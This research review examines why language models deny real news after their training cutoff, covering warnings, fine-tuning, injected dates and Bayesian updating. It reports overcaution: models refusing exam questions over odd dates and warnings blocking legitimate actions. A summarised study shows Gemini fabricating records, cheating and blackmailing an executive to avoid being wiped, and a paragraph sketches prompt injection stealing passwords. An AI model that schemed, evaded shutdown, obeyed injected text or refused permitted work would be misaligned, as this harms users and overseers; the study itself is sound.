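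Lai checked whether the new role had simply made DeepSeek more lenient, and found no evidence that it had. Of 347 fake entertainment articles, DeepSeek caught 51.3% with the original instructions and 53.9% with the new ones, a difference that could easily be chance. DeepSeek was therefore accepting about half of the fakes while also rejecting real stories, and more scepticism would have corrected only the first of these errors.

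### The accident that seemed too unlikely

A genuine report in a Chinese collection of short videos described a man who fell at a construction site, where a steel rod went through his armpit and out of the back of his head. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the video through a fact-checking system in which a small trained network combined the verdicts of two separate GPT-4o checkers.

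One checker examined only the video's images and text. Its output described the accident as "highly improbable", suggested that it might have been exaggerated to attract viewers, and concluded that the video was fake. The other checker searched the web, found no matching report, and treated this as a sign of fabrication. Luo and colleagues point out that a local accident may have no English-language coverage, or that the coverage may use different words. Both checkers wrongly judged the video to be fake, so the combined verdict was also "fake".

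A second genuine video, dated 29 February 2024, concerned President Joe Biden. The checker without search rejected it on the grounds that the date didn't exist because February 2024 had only 28 days, but 2024 was a leap year. Bing's mistake about *Avatar* was also a simple date error that led to the rejection of something true.

Luo and colleagues published counts of every combination of verdicts, so both errors can be calculated. FakeSV is the Chinese collection, and FakeTT contains English-language TikTok videos.

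| System | FakeSV: real called fake | FakeSV: fake called real | FakeTT: real called fake | FakeTT: fake called real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker without search | 5.9% | 49.7% | 36.0% | 45.5% |
| Checker with search | 39.9% | 28.6% | 50.5% | 14.1% |
| Combined system | 22.7% | 7.9% | 11.0% | 18.2% |

The checker with search caught more fakes than the one without, but it also rejected more real videos, including almost seven times as many of the real Chinese ones. The two checkers also had different instructions, so search may not account for the whole difference. But the construction case shows how search can make false rejection worse when a model treats missing results as evidence that an event didn't happen. The search was also narrow, with five short extracts for each query and nothing published after the original fact check.

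### How more suspicion can look like better detection

Suppose a model reads 100 true reports and 100 invented ones, and accepts 90 of the true reports and 40 of the invented ones. After its developer trains it to be more sceptical, it accepts 60 of the true reports and 10 of the invented ones. False acceptance has fallen from 40% to 10%, but false rejection has risen from 10% to 40%, so the model still makes 50 mistakes in 200. A test that contains only misinformation would show the improvement but not the increase in false rejections.

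*Signal detection theory*, a method that psychologists use to study judgements made under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general reluctance to say yes. Let *H* be the share of true reports that the model accepts and *F* the share of invented ones that it accepts. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(90%) is 1.28. Then

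*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The *sensitivity*, *d′*, measures how well the model tells true reports from invented ones, and the *criterion*, *c*, measures how strongly it tends to reject reports of either kind. In the example, *d′* is 1.53 both before and after the training, while *c* rises from −0.51 to 0.51. The training has made the model reject more reports of both kinds without making it any better at telling them apart.

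In a feed of 950 true reports and 50 invented ones, the retrained model would make 385 mistakes, compared with the original's 115. A model that is too quick to call reports false can still score well on a test. Yang and colleagues found that Moonshot-V1 tended to label emotionally charged statements as rumours without good evidence, yet got a relatively high F1 score for detecting rumours.

### What warnings do

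The simplest way to make a model more careful is to warn it. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions they could already answer and a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. They then added a warning to the system prompt, telling the model to rely on its own knowledge if the paragraph appeared incorrect. On one set of questions, the warning reduced the share of false answers that GPT-4o adopted by 69.1 percentage points and the share that GPT-4o mini adopted by 20.1 points. It made little difference to four small open models.

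Every document in that experiment was false, so distrusting them could only improve a model's answers. The same warning could do harm when the document is a true report about Leo XIV. A model whose stored knowledge has Francis as pope may well judge the report incorrect, and following the warning then means answering "Francis".

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a more elaborate warning. They briefed models on persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. Some models were also reminded that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. The models, playing the part of American adults, then rated on a scale of 1 to 7 how believable they found 40 true and 240 invented claims about events after their cutoff.

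Without the reminder, the briefing backfired on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims for which the model reported having no factual basis, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its rating of false ones did not fall, so the gap between them shrank from 0.88 points to 0.44. With the reminder added, the gap grew to 1.96 points, and the model rated true claims higher than it had with the briefing alone. With the full briefing, GPT-4o mini's average rating across all the claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69 for true ones and fell from 3.25 to 2.63 for false ones.

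So a warning doesn't have to make a model doubt true claims, and one extra sentence can change whether it does. The size of the improvement is less certain, because GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. The briefing may have worked partly by helping the models recognise GPT-4o's style.

The study grew out of psychological research on "inoculating" people against misinformation by teaching them about manipulative techniques before they encounter it. Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis of games designed to do this, which found that the games increased scepticism without improving players' ability to tell true from false. In their own experiment with 749 American adults, average belief in true claims was almost the same whichever briefing people received. The full briefing didn't significantly improve people's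 judgement across all the claims, though it did for unfamiliar ones.

### When distrust stops useful work

Models increasingly act on what they read, for example by making payments or changing calendars. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations, each paired with a legitimate notice from the same organisation. A notice might ask for a payment, a password or a change of schedule. Five models rated how credible each notice was and then received a request to act on it with simulated tools. A short warning about misinformation had these effects:

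| Model | Harmful actions, no warning | Harmful actions, warning | Legitimate actions, no warning | Legitimate actions, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

For every hundred notices of each kind, the warning stopped Gemini from taking 22 harmful actions and 41 legitimate ones. It stopped Gemma 2 27B from taking 20 harmful actions and only 7 legitimate ones. Kanaan and colleagues also tried *prebunking*, which adds examples of misleading messages to the warning and explains what is wrong with them. This never worked better than the short warning.

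However, refusing to act on a notice is different from judging it false. Without a warning, the models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had just rated as untrustworthy. A model may also decline to make a payment because payments are risky, even if it accepts that the bill is real.

In a separate test of credibility ratings, most of the warnings and example messages changed the models' criterion (*c*) more than their ability to tell genuine items from the others. Three kinds of added message, one of them unrelated to misinformation, raised *c* for Llama 3.1 8B by 0.28 to 0.33 but changed its *AUC* by less than 0.005. *AUC* is the chance that the model rates a random genuine item above a random item from the other group. For Gemma 2 27B, an unrelated message lowered the average rating of genuine items by 0.30 points and of the others by 0.19.

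This test is weaker than it sounds because many of the items in the other group were true. Language models wrote those items in response to requests for misleading stories, but when two people checked 150 of them, they classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. A model that gave them good ratings was often right. The test does show that extra text in a prompt can easily lower a model's ratings of everything.

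### What training does

Training could produce a more lasting suspicion than warnings, which leave the model itself unchanged. Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 249 false notices that the model should refuse and 249 genuine ones that it should act on. They tested these models, along with models fine-tuned only on genuine notices, on 204 real scams and false claims and 203 genuine requests that had not appeared in training.

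When the models rated each message before acting, the training reduced Llama's harmful actions from 97.2% to 27.3% and its legitimate ones only from 99.5% to 96.6%. Gemma 2 9B's harmful actions fell further, from 98.7% to 15.5%, but so did its legitimate ones, from 99.3% to 83.9%. Both models were trained on the same mixture of examples, so the loss of legitimate actions depends on the model.

*Beyond Belief* did not measure whether a model accepts a true update. The legitimate notices used to test the warning came from fictional organisations, so they didn't contradict anything in the models' stored knowledge. The researchers also had three models rate 466 genuine news items published since September 2024, and all three rated them well above false claims. But they didn't test whether the warnings or the training changed those ratings, so the results don't show whether either makes models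 more likely to deny real news.

The clearest evidence that one-sided training can block true corrections comes from *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), which compared models trained only to resist misleading arguments, only to accept good ones, or to do both. Training only for resistance cut the rate at which models adopted misinformation by 45.69 percentage points on average, but those models did badly at correcting answers that were wrong to begin with. In another test, they almost never abandoned an answer when asked "Are you sure?", but they were right only 43.87% of the time, versus 73.10% for the comparison model. In some runs the model had learned to refuse to answer.

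Training on both skills reduced the adoption of misinformation by nearly as much, 38.13 points, and gave the best results overall. A developer who wants a model to resist false claims should therefore also reward it for accepting true ones that contradict its first answer. The experiments used arguments about questions with known answers, so they don't establish whether the model would show the same balance with news from after the cutoff.

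*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) does not address that balance. It recommends that labelled falsehoods, each paired with a correction, make up 5% to 10% of fine-tuning text. It argues that false claims have characteristic patterns of language, and that models should learn to reject these patterns as well as the particular claims. This could help models reject familiar kinds of hoax. But a true report about the capture of a president shares much of its vocabulary with false ones, and a model trained to react to the wording may reject both.

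Ordinary post-training seems to have the opposite effect. Han and colleagues studied *instruction tuning*, the training that teaches a model to follow users' requests. They presented the same false paragraph either as a message from the user or as an earlier message from the model. Before instruction tuning, all four open models were more easily misled when the paragraph appeared as their own message. Afterwards, three of the four were more easily misled when it came from the user.

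Instruction tuning therefore shifted trust towards the user, whereas ChatGPT and Copilot had dismissed their users' evidence. The experiment can't rule out that some other part of post-training increases distrust. It also required the models to choose one of the listed options, so they couldn't call the paragraph a hoax.

### Questions with false assumptions

Developers may also train models to notice false assumptions in questions, as in "Why did Einstein win two Nobel Prizes?" (he won one). *Wired* asked ChatGPT a question of the same form, why the United States had captured Maduro, and ChatGPT treated the assumption as false even though it was true.

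Models still miss many false assumptions in users' questions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on questions about health, science and general knowledge. The models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false assumptions. So a model that wrongly rejects political news may still accept false claims about health.

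Models can correct false assumptions without objecting to true ones. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, and they wrongly "corrected" only about 1% of the questions whose assumptions were right. But those models could check the assumptions against the image. A model without search has nothing comparable to check for an event after its cutoff. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that when models check assumptions poorly, their answers to ordinary questions get worse.

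### Other explanations for rejecting real news

Missing knowledge is the explanation with the most support. GPT-4o did much worse on recent claims in *RealFactBench*, and giving it a search tool raised its overall score from 64.50% to 83.83%. The true improvement may be smaller, because *RealFactBench* retested only the questions that the model had first got wrong and so would have missed any right answers that searching turned wrong. But missing knowledge doesn't explain why a model answers "false" instead of "unknown".

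Asking a model to judge whether something is credible can also make it reject genuine material that it would otherwise have used. After the fine-tuning in *Beyond Belief*, Gemma 2 9B carried out 83.9% of legitimate requests when it first had to rate their credibility, and 99.0% when it didn't. Tests like Zhang and Stadie's may therefore overstate how often a model rejects news when someone only wants a summary. But nobody had asked ChatGPT whether Maduro's capture was credible when it first denied it, so credibility questions don't explain every rejection.

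The idea that models reject events because they seem implausible is based partly on experiments. *ClashEval* found that models were less likely to accept an altered drug dose the further it was from the correct one. But the altered doses were wrong, so the models were right to reject them. For real news, the main evidence is the reasons models give for their verdicts, such as the remark that the construction accident was improbable, and those may not be what produced the verdicts. Researchers could test whether implausibility is the cause by pairing ordinary true events with extraordinary ones, all from after the cutoff and reported in the same style.

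Models may also have learned to distrust documents in general because some contain hidden instructions. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions on a web page or in a file, such as one telling any model that reads it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Developers train models to ignore such instructions. A model might extend that caution to a document's factual claims, and so doubt an ordinary news article. This is conjecture, since none of these experiments compared how a model treats real news before and after such training.

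The same gap exists for misinformation training in commercial chatbots. Companies rarely publish their training examples, and outsiders usually can't test a model from before and after one stage of training. A developer could run this test by giving both versions the same true and invented reports of events after the cutoff. If the later version rejected more of both, the training would have raised the model's criterion for accepting a report. If it rejected more of the invented reports but no more of the true ones, the denials of real events would have another cause.

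## Does telling a model the date make it accept recent facts?

If a model disbelieves true reports because it has the wrong year, the obvious remedy is to tell it the date. This works only if the date is in the model's context, the model treats it as genuine, and the model concludes that the world has changed since its training text ended. A developer can leave the date out. A model can also reject the date, as Gemini 3 did when Andrej Karpathy gave it the right year and it took this for a trick. Even a model that accepts the year may still name the pope from its training data.

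A model that knows the date and that its cutoff is well in the past still doesn't know what has happened since. It shouldn't deny Leo XIV's election just because it has no record of it, but it also can't rule out the election of the invented Pope Paul VII on those grounds.

No published study appears to have shown models the same reports of recent events under different stated dates and counted how often they rejected them. The closest evidence is a few excerpts from Gemini's reasoning in early 2026. The controlled experiments on dates measure other things, such as whether a date affects a model's answers to maths problems, or whether a model detects that an appointment has passed.

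### How the date gets into the context

Developers who build on a model may not know that it has already received the date. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, without giving it any instructions of his own, and it answered correctly (*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, 2025). When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the correct date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one that supplied the date.

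With open models, the date usually comes from the *chat template*, code distributed with the model that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) found that templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI insert a date, almost always the current one. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B puts the date directly below a line giving the model's cutoff as December 2023, so the model has both dates it needs to work out how old its knowledge is.

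Other templates are less dependable. IBM's and Mistral's add the date only if the developer hasn't written a system prompt, so a developer who adds an unrelated instruction, such as a request for short answers, can remove the date without noticing. Llama 3.1's template doesn't read the computer's clock.

A hidden date can also contradict one that the developer supplies. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that the conflict confused some models but not others, and asked for a way to switch off or override the inserted date.

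### Small changes of date alter unrelated answers

A date can change a model's answers even when the question has nothing to do with time. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, gave nine open models the same standard test questions under every date in 2024, changing nothing but the date in the system prompt. The gap between a model's best and worst day, in percentage points, was as follows:

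| Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Maths word problems | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| Programming | 4.8 | 7.3 |

These are the extremes over a whole year, so two random days would usually differ by much less. No date helped models in general, and a date that raised one model's score above its yearly average was about as likely to lower another's. For Llama 3.1 8B, rewording the system prompt made accuracy vary as much as changing the date did. It therefore seems unlikely that the models were drawing conclusions from the date. Any small change at the start of the text, including a new date, can change a model's answer when two answers are almost equally likely.

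OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed the effect too. Its score on a set of difficult science questions varied by up to 4 points over one week in December 2025.

Zahran and colleagues compared six open models' answers on four tests under pairs of ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026. In the median case, 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong, but the score moved by only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of the answers.

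None of these questions concerned recent events, so the experiments don't show whether a date makes models better or worse at accepting news. They do show that a small test could easily mislead. If a model calls an article a hoax when given one date and accepts it when given another, it may not have reasoned about the date. Researchers would need to try many dates and articles before attributing the change to the model's belief about the current date.

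### Strange dates and refusals

Zahran and colleagues found much larger effects when they used a search algorithm to look for the most disruptive dates among about 3.7 million, covering every year up to 9999. When given a date in the year 3846, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.5 points lower on a set of exam questions.

Ordinary dates caused no comparable drop in scores. Of the dates from 2024 to 2026 that the researchers tested, none lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 5.2 points. An absurd year alone didn't cause a large drop either. When the researchers fixed the day at 14 July and tried years from 1 to 9999, no year lowered the model's score by more than 5.2 points on the exam questions or on maths problems. The large drops therefore depend on particular combinations of day, month and year that a working clock would never produce.

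The smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost up to 20.8 points, under dates in 1941 and 1963. Much of this loss came from refusals, which accounted for 61% of the answers that went from right to wrong on two of the tests. The Llama models' refusals often included objections to the date, and one mentioned that the model's knowledge ended in December 2023 while the current year was 3846. The gap is reasonable to mention, but it doesn't justify refusing to answer an exam question that doesn't depend on the year.

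One possible explanation is that the stated date contradicted the model's cutoff by coming before it. To test this, the researchers changed the cutoff line in Llama 3.2 3B's template. When they moved the cutoff back so that 1941 and 1963 came after it, most of the loss disappeared. But a cutoff in the year 3000 also removed 40% to 61% of the loss, even though it left the contradiction in place. Four models from other developers also had a cutoff line in their templates, but strange dates didn't cause them to refuse in this way.

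A model told that it is 1941 has good reason to doubt it. The case that matters for news is a true date a year or two after the cutoff. At such dates, no model in the experiment had a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

### Gemini's hypothetical present

In February 2026, a Gemini 3 Pro user published excerpts about news from the reasoning that the model displayed before its answers. Gemini had used a search tool to find real reports of events after its training, and in at least one case the prompt also gave the current date, but the model still treated 2026 as hypothetical.

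A user asked Gemini who led the US Department of War. Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but only after reasoning that the search results raised "red flags" because they had dates in 2026 and referred to a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice-president. It reasoned that these details suggested "alternate reality or satire". When asked which language models were the most advanced, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative future models, although both already existed.

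Another question was about Vance hosting an episode of Charlie Kirk's show from the White House. The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, but Gemini concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing how it handled information from the future. It treated the date as further evidence of a test, not as a sign that the results might be genuine, and then planned to answer as though they were true.

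When a user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini considered that the system clock might be wrong, that the user might want predictions, or that the year might be a fictional setting. It decided that the user wanted a forecast written as current news.

According to the user, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. It had the date in its context and apparently didn't believe it, but it answered correctly by reasoning within what it took to be a fictional scenario. A test that scored only the final answers would count this as accepting the date.

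The main problem the user noticed was wasted time and computation. A possibly worse problem is that a model generating text as if it were a forecast may be more likely to fill gaps with events that only sound plausible, which a reader would take for news. The user gave no example of Gemini doing this.

One person chose these excerpts, and the reasoning a model displays isn't always what produces its answer. But the excerpts fit the earlier report that Gemini 3 treated a nonfiction newsletter set in 2025 as fictional. They also show that search results don't always end a model's disbelief, although they did in Karpathy's exchange.

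A model that suspects it is in a simulation is sometimes right. In September 2025, a company tested GPT-5 mini by having it run a simulated business that started on 10 August 2026, but the hidden system prompt contained the real date. The model noticed the conflict and planned to ask whether it should simulate starting from the later date. In other excerpts, a model that had recognised the simulation began to question other details, such as how easily suppliers took payment.

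GPT-5 mini was right because two dates in its context contradicted each other. Gemini's search results matched the date in its prompt and conflicted only with its stored knowledge, which any model should expect to be out of date. A model that can tell these two situations apart can detect a simulation without mistaking real current events for one.

### Might it matter for conduct?

A model that mistakes real events for a simulation might also act less carefully. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied a related question using artificial scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. In one, Gemini must complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, but some of the data is missing and Gemini would have to invent it. In another, it must guess a secret number from unreliable hints, and can cheat by opening the file that contains the number. In the third, it plays a company's AI system that an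 executive is about to wipe, and it can blackmail him with evidence of an affair.

A second model read Gemini's reasoning and judged whether Gemini had recognised that a scenario was artificial. Gemini misbehaved almost as often in the runs where it clearly recognised this as it did overall, although many people assume that models behave better when they notice.

Gemini behaved better than its average when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle or taking part in a simulation without real consequences. This pattern did not always hold. In one run, it identified an ethics test but manipulated the data anyway, calling the task "an incredibly clever puzzle".

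The researchers say they have no direct evidence that these interpretations caused the behavior. Gemini suspected a trap or a simulation in only a few runs, so those two results are less certain than the others.

The study didn't involve training cutoffs or recent news, and Gemini was right that the scenarios were artificial, so the study offers only a reason to investigate whether doubting real dates makes a model behave worse. For example, an assistant with access to a real inbox in 2026 might decide from the dates on the emails that the inbox is fake, then send a message it would otherwise have held back. Gemini has doubted real dates, and it has behaved worse in scenarios it considered unreal, but no one has shown that the first leads to the second. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same realistic task under different dates and counting how often it suspects a simulation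 and how often it misbehaves.

### Noticing that a date has passed

A model can also accept the date and then fail to use it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with conversations that a user resumes after a long break. In one, the user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the records include notes about fasting beforehand and bringing documents. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The records don't show whether the check-up took place, but preparing for it no longer makes sense.

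The researchers tested five models on up to 19 kinds of appointment and gave them the time in five ways. The returns were 30 or 120 days after the appointment, except in the last row, which includes only 30-day returns.

| How the model could learn the time | Replies that treated the past appointment as still to come |
|---|---|
| It could look at a clock tool | 73 of 124 |
| The user's message included the current date | 28 of 118 |
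| The context already contained a clock reading | 32 of 124 |
| A note gave both dates and stated that the appointment date had passed | 0 of 189 |
| The user asked for an answer as of a named date | 0 of 69 |

The models could compare dates. Four of the five answered at least 69 of 70 simple date questions correctly. In the first three conditions, 346 replies came with visible reasoning, and in 342 of them the model noted that the appointment date had passed. In 116 of those 342, it still told the user to prepare.

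DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 58 of the 116 failures and Qwen3.5 for 53, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had none in 84 replies. The records also contained an old plan to rest "tonight" and resume preparing the next day, which the weaker models sometimes repeated almost word for word. Records without a plan to copy might have caused fewer errors.

The note that worked perfectly stated the result of the comparison, so the model didn't have to work it out. But with that note, 102 of the 189 replies used wording associated with a completed appointment, though nothing in the records showed that the user had gone. Some of that wording was hedged, so the count overstates how often the model made this mistake. Still, a passed date shows only that an event could have happened, so a model that assumes it did is replacing an outdated answer with an unsupported one.

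The error rates in this experiment don't apply to news, because the conversations were invented and no reply required a model to accept a surprising report. The finding that a model can reason correctly about the date and still answer wrongly does apply. ChatGPT had done something similar when it described how it should respond to the report of Maduro's capture and then went back to denying it.

Time also matters when a model decides whether to check something again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compared models' choices between using a tool and answering directly with the choices people made after the same interval. Even with timestamps on the messages, no model scored above 65% on a measure of agreement with people. Models sometimes relied on old information and sometimes repeated a check needlessly. Instructions helped most models only a little, while training aimed at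 the problem looked more promising. The study tested 2025 models, but a chatbot deciding whether to search the news faces the same kind of choice.

### Where the date appears

Vietnam's 2025 reform, which merged many provinces, provides a test closer to real updates. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models on old addresses and found at least 20 that had learned about the reform. Of those 20, 14 mostly answered plain questions as if it hadn't happened, giving only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised the share of up-to-date answers, in the best case to 100%.

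The position of the date made a large difference. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, the researchers put the current date in the system prompt and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Ten of twelve models gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. When the researchers turned reasoning on and began the question with "as of" and the date, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Reasoning explains part of the difference, but for most models a date in the question also worked better than the same date in the system prompt. The researchers designed the follow-up after seeing their earlier results and ran each setting only once.

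A possible explanation is that a date conveys different things in the system prompt and in the question. A date in the system prompt gives the time of the conversation, while the date in "As of 1 December 2026, which province is this address in?" also specifies the period the answer should describe. Someone who asks about an old address without giving a date might want the old province, so a model could use the correct current date and still give the old name. If so, the mistake comes from how the model interprets the question, not from an error about the current date. Google advises developers who use Gemini to restate the year in their instructions, which at least makes the date harder to overlook.

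Including the date in a question also helps models name the current office-holder, though not in every case. Phan and Nguyen report that a one-line date restored the newer name 61% to 81% of the time in cases where Hossain and colleagues had found that a model knew both names but preferred the older one. Averaged over all the changes of office in the test, including those the models may not have known about, the date raised the newer name's probability by only 1.5 to 4.9 percentage points per token.

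In both experiments, telling the model the date helped it retrieve a change that was already in its training data. This can correct an outdated answer about an event before the cutoff. The model has nothing to retrieve about an event after the cutoff, so the date can only make it more likely to accept a report of the event or to search for one.

### Which date on a document?

Search results usually include their own dates, and a model has to work out what each one means. A page may have separate dates for when it was written, when it was last revised, and when a search tool downloaded it. Only the first two indicate how current the contents are.

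*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can ignore the download date. Each model received two versions of a Wikipedia page, both with their true revision dates. The August 2024 version of the page for ice hockey player Jordan Harris lists him with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 version lists him with the Boston Bruins. The question asks for his team as of 16 July 2025, so the answer is Boston.

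The researchers then labelled one version as downloaded on 16 July and the other on 17 July, and swapped the labels. Swapping them doesn't change which version is newer. But when the older version had the download date that matched the question, the accuracy of five open models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points across 595 pages. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77.1% correct to 28.3%. Telling the models not to choose by download date barely helped. The effect was larger with invented companies, so it doesn't depend on the models remembering the older answer.

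The strongest recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did much better, losing between 0.4 and 2.3 points on the Wikipedia pages, which could be chance. Both always reason before answering, which may partly explain their smaller losses, since letting Qwen3.5 reason reduced its loss from 30.1 points to 11.1. But Nemotron 3 Nano, another reasoning model, lost 51.8 points. A misleading download date therefore seems to be a minor problem for current leading models, at least when the revision dates are also visible.

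Correct dates may not be enough either, because a document's date doesn't show when its contents stopped being true. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected real reversals in medicine, law, software and company policy. For 50 of them, they showed a model the old guidance and changed only the date on which it had to answer, from before the guidance expired to after. This made little difference. When they also stated when the guidance had expired, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on whether the statement was in prose or a table. Two smaller models improved less.

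The larger models could therefore compare dates and act on the result once they knew which dates to compare. A model given only the date of the guidance and today's date has to know from another source that the guidance has since been withdrawn. The same limit applies to news. An operator can attach an expiry date to a rule that has already changed, but not to the name of the current pope, because no one knows when he will die.

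### A newer date and a better source

Old documents cause errors, and having models prefer newer ones can help when the dates are accurate. Ahmed and colleagues tested a system that ranked search results partly by date. With accurate dates, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. Wrong dates could cause the system to rank outdated documents higher.

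Models may favour recent dates without any instruction to do so. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models from 2023 and 2024 rank 100 passages by relevance to a search. The researchers then gave the passages false publication dates one year apart, from 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the lowest-ranked. When the models ranked the passages again, every model moved up some of those with newer dates. The average date of the top ten passages became up to 4.78 years more recent.

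That is a small shift, since ranking purely by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer. The dates mattered more when two passages were equally relevant. Putting a 1980 date on the passage the model preferred and a 2025 date on the other reversed up to 25% of its choices on average. A website could exploit this by correcting a typo and marking the page as updated.

A document with a recent date can describe a recent event, but the date doesn't show whether the publisher is honest or careful, since anyone can put today's date on an invented story. Models have to judge the source separately, and they don't always rely on a source they recognise as good. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) gave models sources with different track records. Three Qwen models identified the more reliable source almost every time, but swapping the sources' records changed their final choices by at most 4 percentage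 points. Other models identified the reliable source about as well and gave its record much more weight.

To measure a source's influence, researchers have to keep the claims equally believable. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) does this for conflicts between sources such as governments, newspapers and social media. A test of recent news could add dates to that design, for example by pairing a newspaper report from last week with a contradictory social media post from this morning, then swapping the dates. The swap would show whether the model was responding to the date, by always following the later item, or to the source, by always following the newspaper.

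## Which changes should a model expect, and how much evidence do the others need?

A model can use today's date and its training cutoff to infer that some elections have since taken place on schedule and that some leaders have probably left office, though it can't determine exactly what has happened. Reports of these expected changes need less evidence than reports of unexpected ones.

### Scheduled, likely and unanticipated changes

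Elections, ends of terms and sports tournaments are *scheduled changes*. New York City elects its mayor every four years, so a model trained before November 2025 could work out that Eric Adams's term would end on 31 December of that year. In April 2026, ChatGPT told Abe Gurko that Adams was still mayor. The date alone was a reason to doubt this, because Adams could have stayed in office only by winning again.

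A schedule is evidence that a vote took place, but not of who won. Pęzik and colleagues mention a question about who won the 2025 US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula. A model that has no text about the match can assign a high probability to one of them having won, but has only an even chance of naming the winner.

Scheduled events don't always happen on time. Organisers moved the 2020 Tokyo Olympics and the Euro 2020 football championship to 2021 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. A model with a 2019 cutoff would have been wrong to state in late August 2020 that Tokyo had just hosted the Games.

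Other changes are *likely but undated*. Popes die or resign, prime ministers lose the support of their parties, and companies replace their chief executives. A model can't predict the dates of these events, but the chance that any one of them has happened grows with the time since the cutoff.

A model has little reason to expect any particular *unanticipated change*, such as the US capture of Nicolás Maduro, however much time has passed. But surprising events happen every year, so a model should expect to read about a few.

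One change can also make another predictable. Pope Francis's death wasn't scheduled, but church law requires the cardinals to begin a conclave within about 20 days of a pope's death. A model that accepts a report of the death should therefore expect a new pope within weeks, though it can't identify him in advance.

### How much a report should change the odds

*Bayes' rule* shows how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*):

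odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A ratio of 10 favours the claim, a ratio of 0.1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

One example is the ABC News report about Pope Leo from late September 2026, shown to a model with a March 2025 cutoff. The numbers here are illustrative, not measurements. The Catholic Church has had 267 popes in almost 2,000 years, about one every 7.5 years. If a change of pope is equally likely at any time, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/7.5). For the 18 months between the cutoff and the report, the chance is about 18%.

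A probability of 18% corresponds to odds of 0.22. If the report is ten times as likely when there is a new pope as when there isn't, the odds rise to 2.2, a probability of about 69%. Even a single report of modest quality should then lead the model to think a new pope more likely than not. The 7.5-year average doesn't account for Francis's age of 88, so a careful model would start above 18%.

The same steps give very different results with other inputs:

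| Claim | Probability before the report | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pope, 18 months since the cutoff | 18% | 10 | 69% |
| New pope, model assumes 0.1 years since the cutoff | 1.3% | 10 | 12% |
| Unanticipated event | 0.1% | 10 | 1% |
| Unanticipated event, stronger evidence | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% |

The models in the first two rows read the same report and trust it equally. The second ends up at 12% only because it assumes that little more than a month has passed, as a model might if it mistakes its training cutoff for the present date. Correcting the date would therefore make a report of a new pope much more believable to the model, but it would help much less with an unanticipated event, which stays improbable even over 18 months.

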